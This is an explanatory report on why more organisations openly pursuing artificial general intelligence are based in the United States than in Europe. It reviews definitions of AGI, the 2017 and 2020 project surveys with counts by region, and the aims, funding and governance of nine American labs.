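# Organisations openly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and why more of them are in the United States than in Europe

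## What it means to pursue artificial general intelligence openly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing.

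Several leading AI companies, together worth more than a trillion dollars, now say they are racing toward AGI (Fortune, 2026). More organisations with this aim are based in the United States than in Europe. To explain this difference, it helps to know what these organisations are promising, how far to believe them, and how to decide which country each belongs to.

### Definitions by work, by ability and by level

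OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it uses a looser description, systems "generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition gives outsiders something to measure and leaves open how the system works inside. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) criticise it in a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, because some things that people count as intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear monetary value. A system may also be capable of a job that the law bars it from doing, so a test of realised economic value would measure deployment as well as ability.

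A definition of AGI can also be explicitly financial. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because the partnership agreement excluded Microsoft from the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI built. Under such terms, a company can gain or lose a great deal by declaring AGI, even if the technology has not changed.

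Other researchers ask what a mind can do, whether or not anyone would pay for it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results, and take ten broad abilities from it:

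- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. Because the weights are equal, a system that proves new theorems earns at most ten points for mathematics, and a system that cannot retain what it learned yesterday loses up to ten. That loss is part of the reason GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored only 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A machine could reach 100% and still lack the specialised know-how of a tax lawyer. It could also make a fortune with a much lower score.

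Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, divide the mind differently, into ten faculties that include attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then calculating the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The results form a profile and are not combined into a total, which could hide a weakness behind a strength. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each, and they leave readers to decide whether to call that AGI.

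Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, and it may do far better on a few of them. The scheme is useful here mainly because rival ideas of AGI correspond to different levels.

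| Level | Standard on most non-physical tasks | Idea of AGI that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | The view that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's: a machine that does the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's, in the Charter |
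| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Artificial superintelligence |

Two labs can therefore both announce that they are building AGI when one means a system that matches the typical skilled adult and the other means one that matches the top 1%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the scheme because it classes systems only as narrow or general, and that they proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

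Forecasts for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. He was responding to a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, based on an AI building a company worth a billion dollars, which few researchers accept, according to Fortune. Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

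### Superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at almost all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines it similarly, as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", and dismisses AGI as a much vaguer goalpost. The DeepMind levels set a lower bar. In the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system counts as superintelligent once it outperforms every human, however small the margin.

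Toner, a policy researcher, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" fuzzy clouds and thinks only "superintelligence" is still useful. A vague term can indicate a direction as long as the thing it describes is far away. Superintelligence is still far enough off for that, but today's systems already meet some people's definitions of AGI while falling well short of others', so "AGI" no longer indicates a clear direction.

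Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead uses "powerful AI" for a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he uses again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

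Amodei's description sets a harder target than most definitions of AGI. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would satisfy OpenAI's Charter but could still fall short of his description. A lab that avoids the term AGI is therefore not necessarily less ambitious.

### Aim, activity and capacity

A company can publicly name AGI as its goal without doing research that could lead to it, or without having the money, chips and people to keep up with the leaders.

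Many organisations profess a focus on AGI but show hardly any other sign of working on it. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every AGI project in the world for their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They found so many of this kind that they listed them in a separate appendix, outside the main count.

An organisation can also do work relevant to AGI without aiming to build it. Blue Brain, a university project in Lausanne, Switzerland, simulated brain tissue on computers to understand the brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted it as an AGI project because they treat a computer emulation of a brain as a type of AGI, whatever its makers call it. However, funding for neuroscience does not pay for training a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time).

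The survey used a stricter rule for deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's chatbots. It included groups that worked solely on deep learning only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there was far too much deep learning to go through project by project. A well-funded lab could therefore do much the same research as OpenAI and be missing from the list because its leaders never used the phrase.

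Capacity is the hardest of these to judge from outside. It depends on talent, funding, computing power and management, much of which companies don't disclose, and on whether the technical approach can work at all, which experts dispute. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough proxy and warned that it might mislead. Their top class began at about fifty full-time staff, so it would include both a lab of sixty people with rented chips and a company with thousands of employees and its own data centres, though only the company can train a frontier model. The list of active projects also included Animats, a small project led by researchers in Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, even though it had far fewer resources than OpenAI.

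### Why a stated aim is imperfect evidence

Companies have reasons to talk about AGI that have little to do with their research plans. Fortune observed in March 2025 that predictions of its imminent arrival help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many researchers regard these predictions as marketing. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues that firms such as OpenAI seized on the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. The prospect of AGI plausibly helps with hiring too, since an ambitious researcher may prefer a lab that claims to be working on the biggest problem in the field.

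Companies may also have reasons to stop saying they are pursuing AGI. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful" term, Gizmodo reported, and other executives also began to hedge. Fortune (2025) reported that month that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspected an attempt to confuse the issue and escape regulation. The accusation is difficult to test, because an executive who had lost patience with a vague word would talk in much the same way.

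OpenAI's documents suggest that the company talks about AGI less than it did but wants it as much as before, so a change of vocabulary may prove little about a company's aims. The Charter contains "AGI" twelve times. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, used it twice, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported the new text under the words "Less AGI, more power question". However, one of those two uses is in the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and Altman also wrote of superintelligence and of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible.

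Counting every company that mentions AGI would be the opposite mistake. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found 29 companies that had used AGI language since 2023 in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. But a company can mention AGI in a filing as a risk to its business, or as something a partner is working on.

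An organisation can reasonably be said to have a stated aim of building artificial general intelligence if it, or a leader speaking for it, publicly says it is trying to build a system that would meet one of the definitions above, whatever name it uses. Forecasting such a system, warning about it or investing in somebody else's attempt does not count.

### Placing an organisation on the map

Counting projects by country requires a rule for those based in one country and owned by a company in another. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. Fitzgerald and colleagues assign each project to one lead country, where its administrative or operational leadership sits, and list the countries of branch offices and partner institutions separately. DeepMind is British under that rule but would be American if classified by its owner, which can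 decide how much money and how many chips it gets.

An organisation's staff may work in a different country from its leadership. *Levels of AGI* lists eight authors, all at Google DeepMind. Three gave London as their place of work, and five gave Seattle or Mountain View, California. One paper is a small sample, but it illustrates how a British lab can employ many people in America. A lab's chips need not be where its leaders or staff are, either. Altman describes OpenAI as pushing to build data centres "all around the world".

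These rules serve different purposes. The owner's country helps show who ultimately controls a lab, the staff's workplace helps show where the skills are, and the location of the chips helps show which government could tax them or cut off their power. Lead country is the best default because it shows where people direct the work, as long as the owner's country is listed beside it wherever the two differ.

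In this report, Europe means the European Union (EU) together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Ukraine. Fitzgerald and colleagues named four projects as the largest of 2020: OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a research consortium based, like Blue Brain, in Lausanne. Three of the four were European, but none had its lead country in the EU, which the United Kingdom had left that January. The Human Brain Project did have large-scale support from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A count for the EU alone would miss most of Europe's biggest projects of that year. The EU is still the right unit for questions about EU law, because the United Kingdom and Switzerland make their own rules.

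## What the surveys of 2017 and 2020 counted

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, by Seth Baum, listed 45 projects in 2017. A second survey, by Fitzgerald and colleagues including Baum, listed 72 in 2020. Both lists predate ChatGPT and the spending that followed it, so they don't show who leads today, but they are still a useful baseline because they include lesser-known projects.

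### How the researchers searched

For the 2017 survey, Baum started with eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists, then added keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues read the newer issues and proceedings and searched Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Readers of the first survey also sent in suggestions.

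These extra sources account for nearly all of the apparent growth of 27 projects between the two surveys. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 33 had been on Baum's list and 39 had not, but 24 of those 39 had already been running in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues added those 24, and one more that had since stopped, to the original 45. This raised the 2017 total to 70, which means the field had grown by two projects in three years. By this recount, 57 projects were active in both years and 15 had started in between.

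With Baum's methods alone, the 2020 survey would have counted 46 projects, one more than the 2017 survey. Of the 39 new projects, 14 came from Crunchbase and 11 from GitHub. Most were tiny, and 37 fell into the two smallest of the survey's five size classes.

The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had shown some public sign of activity from 2018 to 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The sign did not have to show progress on AGI, since a company might do that work in private. Projects that closed during those three years also stayed on the list. The 72 include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had shut down by the time the survey came out.

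In hindsight, the most important rule was to leave out deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all, and including the whole field would have shown only that a great many people were doing deep learning.

They searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. They also left out Google Brain, a Google research group that had done some AGI work with DeepMind, because it concentrated on narrow AI. None of these eight is European and six are American, so a looser rule would probably have widened the American lead. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the field would look very different if AGI could come from deep learning. Today's frontier models all use deep learning, so the rule excluded some groups that later became important.

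### Countries and sizes

The survey counted 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries, but only 23 of those countries led a project. The rest were included as partners, and writing papers together was usually not enough to make a country a partner. The Human Brain Project in Lausanne had partners in 18 countries, six of which (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) appear on the survey's map only because they took part in that project.

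The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India two, and fifteen other countries one each. Two projects gave no location. Germany, the largest economy in the EU, led none and was a partner in three. California alone led 13. Universities accounted for much of the spread across the rest of the country, while the companies were mainly in and around Austin, New York, Portland, Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area.

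Fitzgerald and colleagues based the size classes mainly on full-time staff:

- small: about 5 or fewer
- small-medium: about 5 to 15
- medium: about 15 to 30
- medium-large: about 30 to 50
- large: about 50 or more

The surveys also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications and funding, so the number of staff alone did not determine a group's size class. Where a group also did other AI research, the surveys tried to assess only its AGI work. Microsoft Research AI was therefore classed as medium-large, although it had more than 100 researchers.

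Private companies ran 39 of the 72 projects counted in 2020, wholly or in part, and universities ran 15. In the recount for 2017, companies ran 32 and universities 21, so the work was already moving out of universities. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project.

### One list, three regional counts

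The survey has an entry for every project with its lead country and size, which makes it possible to add up the regions.

| Lead region | Small | Small-medium | Medium | Medium-large | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Europe | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| *of which today's EU* | *4* | *2* | *2* | *0* | *0* | *8* |
| China | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
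| Elsewhere | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| No location given | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 23 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

By number of projects, the United States led Europe by almost two to one and the EU by four to one.

Europe had fewer projects than the United States, but it had three of the four large ones, all outside the EU. The fourth was OpenAI. About a third of the projects in each region were medium or larger, 11 of 32 in the United States and 6 of 17 in Europe.

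The American lead appears smaller when size is taken into account. If every project had only the minimum staff for its class, and the small ones had nobody, the American projects would have employed 280 people and the European ones 220. That is a ratio of about 1.3 to one, compared with almost two to one when projects are counted equally. The estimate is rough, because the classes reflect more than staff, and the real numbers were higher, since the top class has no upper limit.

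Counting DeepMind as American, like its owner Google, hardly changes the totals, which become 33 for the United States and 16 for Europe. But the staff estimate becomes 330 to 170, so the gap is again almost two to one. Europe nearly matches the United States in staff only if DeepMind counts as European.

Apart from DeepMind, which had an American owner, Europe's large projects in 2020 were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had founded both, and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne led them. Neither is a good example of an organisation openly pursuing AGI, because both were neuroscience projects. The Human Brain Project aimed to understand cognition, study diseases and reduce the need for animal experiments. The next biggest European projects were GoodAI in Prague, NNAISENSE in Lugano and SingularityNET in the Netherlands, all of medium size.

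The American total should also be discounted, because it includes six university-led projects that were not on the path to today's frontier models: ACT-R, Soar, LIDA, NARS, Sigma and CLARION. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, traces all six to symbolic AI, the older tradition in which researchers program knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand. Yamakawa, who headed one of the 72 projects, also names several that began around 2015, as deep learning advanced. They include OpenAI and two European projects, GoodAI and NNAISENSE. Europeans had tried deep learning, the approach that later succeeded, but their independent attempts were much smaller than OpenAI.

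Some regional totals also depend on debatable decisions about where a project belonged. The 2017 survey listed China as the lead country for SingularityNET, which runs an online market for AI services, while the 2020 survey listed the Netherlands. The 2020 survey also moved Susaro, a small company, from the United Kingdom to the United States, although its main list still describes the company as based near Cambridge in England. Counting Susaro as British would give the United States 31 projects and Europe 18. Such changes would not erase the American lead, but they matter for a total as small as the EU's eight.

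### What became of the four largest

OpenAI and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, went on to build frontier models. The two projects in Lausanne have ended.

The Human Brain Project began in 2013, when the European Commission committed $1 billion over ten years. The Commission hoped that simulating a brain on computers could revive the European economy. Markram led the project at first, but it was reorganised after prolonged criticism. It closed in September 2023 at the end of its funding period, leaving EBRAINS, a set of shared data and computing services for brain researchers.

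The Commission committed as much to the Human Brain Project as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. But the project listed 140 participating institutions, and an even split would have given each of them about $700,000 a year. The money had to cover medical data, robotics and brain-like computer hardware as well as simulation. Because the project served a whole scientific field, its budget is a poor measure of how much Europe was spending on AGI.

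Blue Brain, which Markram had started in 2005, closed at the end of 2024. A new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software. DeepMind is the only one of Europe's three large projects of 2020 that is still running.

### Gaps in the lists

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English and warned that they were especially likely to miss projects that worked in other languages. Their count of five for China is therefore one of the least reliable figures in the survey. The English-only search could also have missed small groups in Germany or France, though a large lab there would have been hard to overlook.

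The surveys also relied entirely on public information. Six projects that were running in 2017 became visible only later, so the 2020 survey assumed that it had missed about six more. A secret military project would not have shown up either. The survey therefore treated its count of 72 as a minimum.

In another sense, 72 is too high a count. Each project added one to its country's total, though the smallest looked like one person's hobby and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, one of the EU's eight, was the work of a programmer whose Dublin company had dissolved in March 2020. The number of projects in a country is therefore a poor measure of its ability to build AGI.

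A well-known forum post about AI governance in the EU lists eleven EU projects and cites the 2020 survey as the source, but only eight of them match the EU projects in the table above. Two of the others, EleutherAI and the German company Aleph Alpha, are not among the 72, so the post doesn't contradict the finding that Germany led none. The third, the Swedish project Alice in Wonderland, had been on Baum's list but was inactive by 2020.

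No later census of this kind appears to exist. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the 2020 survey. Anthony Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* gives a more recent list of companies that have said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, either in public or in reply to a 2024 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute. The list is not meant to cover every project, so its length cannot show whether the field has grown since 2020. It includes Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, after both surveys.

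## American organisations that state the aim

At least nine American organisations say, in their own documents or through their leaders, that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Eight of the nine began after the 2020 survey. The list covers the largest labs and a few start-ups whose founders have stated the aim in public, so it is not a census like that survey.

| Organisation | Began | Legal form | Headquarters | Name for the aim |
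|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent labs** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 2015 | For-profit company under a non-profit foundation | San Francisco | AGI |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | San Francisco | Powerful AI |
| **Units of large technology companies** | | | | |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Part of Meta | Menlo Park, California | Personal superintelligence |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | Part of SpaceX | Palo Alto, California (parent in Texas) | AGI, in Elon Musk's remarks |
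| Microsoft's Superintelligence team | 2025 | Part of Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Humanist superintelligence |
| Amazon's AGI group | 2023 | Part of Amazon | Seattle | AGI |
| **Research start-ups** | | | | |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Private company | Palo Alto | Safe superintelligence |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Private company | New York | Superintelligence |
| Keen Technologies | 2022 | Private company | Dallas | AGI |

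None of these organisations can say when it will reach its goal, so each needs someone willing to fund the work until then. The grouping matters because the funder is different for an independent lab, a unit of a large company and a start-up with no product to sell.

### Independent labs with outside investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its 2018 Charter, it undertook to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build it. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Altman did not repeat that promise in the principles of April 2026, and wrote only of periods when OpenAI would need to work with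 "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

The company's official mission is less direct than the Charter. It is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which OpenAI could in principle do without building anything. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) traced the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut a longer statement to that one sentence, removing its mention of safety. Gioino (2026) linked this removal to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, which brought investors with a direct share of the profits onto the board.

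AGI still remained after the cut. Bret Taylor, who chairs the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, repeated the sentence in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with the same sentence in June. Euronews (2026) is right that AGI was nearly the whole subject in 2018 and is now one part of a wider business. That business includes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 models. Since the autumn of 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and the Foundation controls it.

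Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, has been a public benefit corporation for longer. This legal form requires a company to balance its shareholders' interests with its public purpose, which in Anthropic's case is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In October 2026 the company applied to sell shares to the public. The page announcing this (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's mission as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks, a description that does not mention building AGI.

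Anthropic belongs in this group because of what its leaders say they expect to build, such as Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and because of its business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share registration, identifies the core of that plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that expects its models to take over a leading lab's research is aiming at something most definitions would count as AGI.

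Like Dario Amodei, his co-founder Ben Mann avoids the word "AGI". Mann prefers "transformative AI" because it can be measured, Fletcher and Khan report. In his test, an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer would hire it. Transformative AI has arrived once agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Daniela Amodei has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist, since Claude can write code about as well as the company's best engineers, which would make "AGI" a poor name for a goal.

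An independent lab has to raise money repeatedly without being able to promise investors a date for AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic do this by selling the models they build along the way. Altman calls OpenAI's version "iterative deployment" and gives a safety reason for it: society needs to get used to each level of AI before the next one arrives. Selling these models also brings in customers years before anyone has AGI, and investors can judge each new model instead of relying on a forecast.

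The legal forms are meant to stop customers and investors from displacing the aim, though how well they work is uncertain. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its mission, but by Mowshowitz's reading the founders hold a special class of shares and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left, so for now the aim's protection depends mostly on the founders. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) adds that the stock market will bring new pressure for profit, and that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its commitment.

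### Units inside large technology companies

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put all the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 30 June 2025. In a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, he wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and promised to do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Eighteen months earlier Zuckerberg had described the goal as general intelligence, so the new name implies a more ambitious goal.

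Meta's target has since become harder to identify. Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, describes "personal superintelligence" as an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf". Osmonbekov (2026) notes that its examples are domestic: helping people sleep, lift weights and bake. An assistant could do all of this without outperforming any expert. The word "personal" refers to who should have the technology, and PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay. The 2025 memo is therefore better evidence of an aim to build superintelligence than the longer, more recent essay. Meta's current models are called Muse, and Zuckerberg has promised to release some of them openly, including a version of the coding model Muse Spark, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test*.

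SpaceXAI began as xAI, an independent lab that Elon Musk launched in July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Days later Musk said that the plan was "to build a good AGI" for that purpose (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. When Musk announced the takeover, he spoke of "scaling to make a sentient sun" and did not mention Grok, the lab's chatbot (Fortune, 2026). In May he said that xAI would no longer be a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI (Tesla North, 2026, *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand*).

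SpaceXAI's descriptions of itself still refer to understanding the universe but don't mention AGI. Its *Careers* page gives the mission as "to understand the universe", and *Understand the Universe* says that the company builds tools to speed up scientific discovery. Musk still uses the term AGI. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A month later, somebody asked Musk online how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, and he answered that AGI would be Grok 5, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

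That is a leader's public statement on the organisation's behalf, so SpaceXAI counts, but Musk's use of the term AGI varies with the occasion. Fletcher and Khan report that in the lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's side claimed GPT-4 had already reached a form of AGI. It is difficult to hold both that OpenAI had AGI in 2023 and that SpaceXAI's much stronger models of 2026 are not AGI.

Microsoft began openly pursuing AGI on its own after renegotiating its agreement with OpenAI. The earlier terms had barred it from doing so and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model, Fortune (2025) reported. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of its size. He announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025.

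Microsoft's aim is the least clear of the nine. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and tends to specialise. Suleyman argued that nobody knows how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and that a set of specialised systems should pose a less severe problem. The leading example was a medical system that solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. By the definitions in the first section, that is narrow AI at a very high level. A collection of such systems might together be general, but Suleyman contrasted the plan with AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

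The team's language has moved further from superintelligence since then. In June 2026, Microsoft AI was still building towards humanist superintelligence but described it as state-of-the-art AI that serves people, according to the keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026*. In November, when it released seven models for coding, security, images and other uses, its stated mission was to build customers "the very best models in the world" (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who was leading the team by August, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency, but a company can be self-sufficient in AI models without building AGI. Microsoft stays on the list because of its 2025 announcement and the team's name, though a stricter reader could fairly leave it out.

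Amazon uses the term AGI in the name of a group but has said little about it. The company formed its AGI organisation in 2023 under Rohit Prasad, who had worked on the voice assistant Alexa, and the group released the Nova family of models in December 2024. That month Amazon also opened the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco under David Luan, to work on agents that can use a computer. In a 2025 interview, Luan described AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they want on a computer. This is a lower bar than OpenAI's, because a model can help with a task that it could not do alone. In December 2025 Amazon moved the AGI group into a larger division that also included its chip design and quantum computing work, under Peter DeSantis, a senior executive from its cloud business.

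All four units can pursue AGI without a deadline because their parent companies have other income. PPC Land reports that advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The parents can also use what the units produce along the way. Better models improve Meta's apps, and Microsoft's own models make it less dependent on OpenAI, so the spending can make sense even to a director who thinks AGI is unachievable. SpaceX also gains from a competitor's ambitions, because Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

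This arrangement is weak because the chief executive controls the aim. A unit has no charter, trust or foundation, so its parent company can rename it, merge it or give it more ordinary work without asking anyone outside. The focus of Microsoft's team, for example, changed from superintelligence to self-sufficiency in about nine months.

### Research start-ups with little to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to sell nothing before that, and argued that this would free their work on safety from short-term commercial pressure. They also thought that a lab with products would be forced into a race. Their plan is the opposite of OpenAI's iterative deployment, which Altman thinks helps people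 learn to handle AI by living with each version.

Sutskever later softened the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he saw merit in releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to take powerful AI seriously until they have seen it. He also criticised the term "AGI" for suggesting a machine that can already do everything, whereas people know little at first and learn a job by doing it. In his view, a superintelligence might be a system that can learn any job very quickly, and it could be released before it had learned most of them.

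Reflection AI, which Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded in 2024, took a more commercial approach. When it launched publicly in March 2025, it said it was building superintelligent autonomous systems and would start with software that writes code. It reasoned that an AI that programs well can operate almost anything a computer controls. John Carmack, the programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, announced Keen Technologies, a much smaller venture, as an AGI company in 2022, and in 2025 showed a robot learning to play old Atari games with a physical joystick. Keen is betting that today's language models lack something basic about learning from experience, so it does not sell a chatbot or need the computing power of a frontier lab.

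A start-up of this kind depends on its founders' reputation, because investors cannot judge its progress by sales. It can pursue an aim with no deadline until its initial funding runs out. Low costs allow Keen to work for years on a problem that would bankrupt a company training frontier models. Departures hurt these start-ups more than they would other companies, because investors are mostly paying for the people. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta a year after the start-up was founded, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

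Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in San Francisco in 2025, presented itself as a maker of AI that people can understand and customise, not as a company aiming to build AGI. Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the start-up attracted researchers from several leading labs. A number of its staff moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs in what The Next Web called "a systematic raid", and could begin pursuing superintelligence there with the same skills.

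### The same people, in several labs

Five of the eight organisations other than OpenAI had a founder or first leader who had co-founded or worked at OpenAI or DeepMind.

- From OpenAI: Anthropic (the Amodeis, Mann and others), xAI (Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018) and Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever and Levy).
- From DeepMind: Microsoft's Superintelligence team (Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind) and Reflection AI (Laskin and Antonoglou).

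Amazon and Meta gained their links to OpenAI by hiring. Luan had been a vice-president at OpenAI before co-founding Adept, a start-up whose leading staff Amazon hired in 2024. Meta made Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new labs. Only Keen has little connection to OpenAI.

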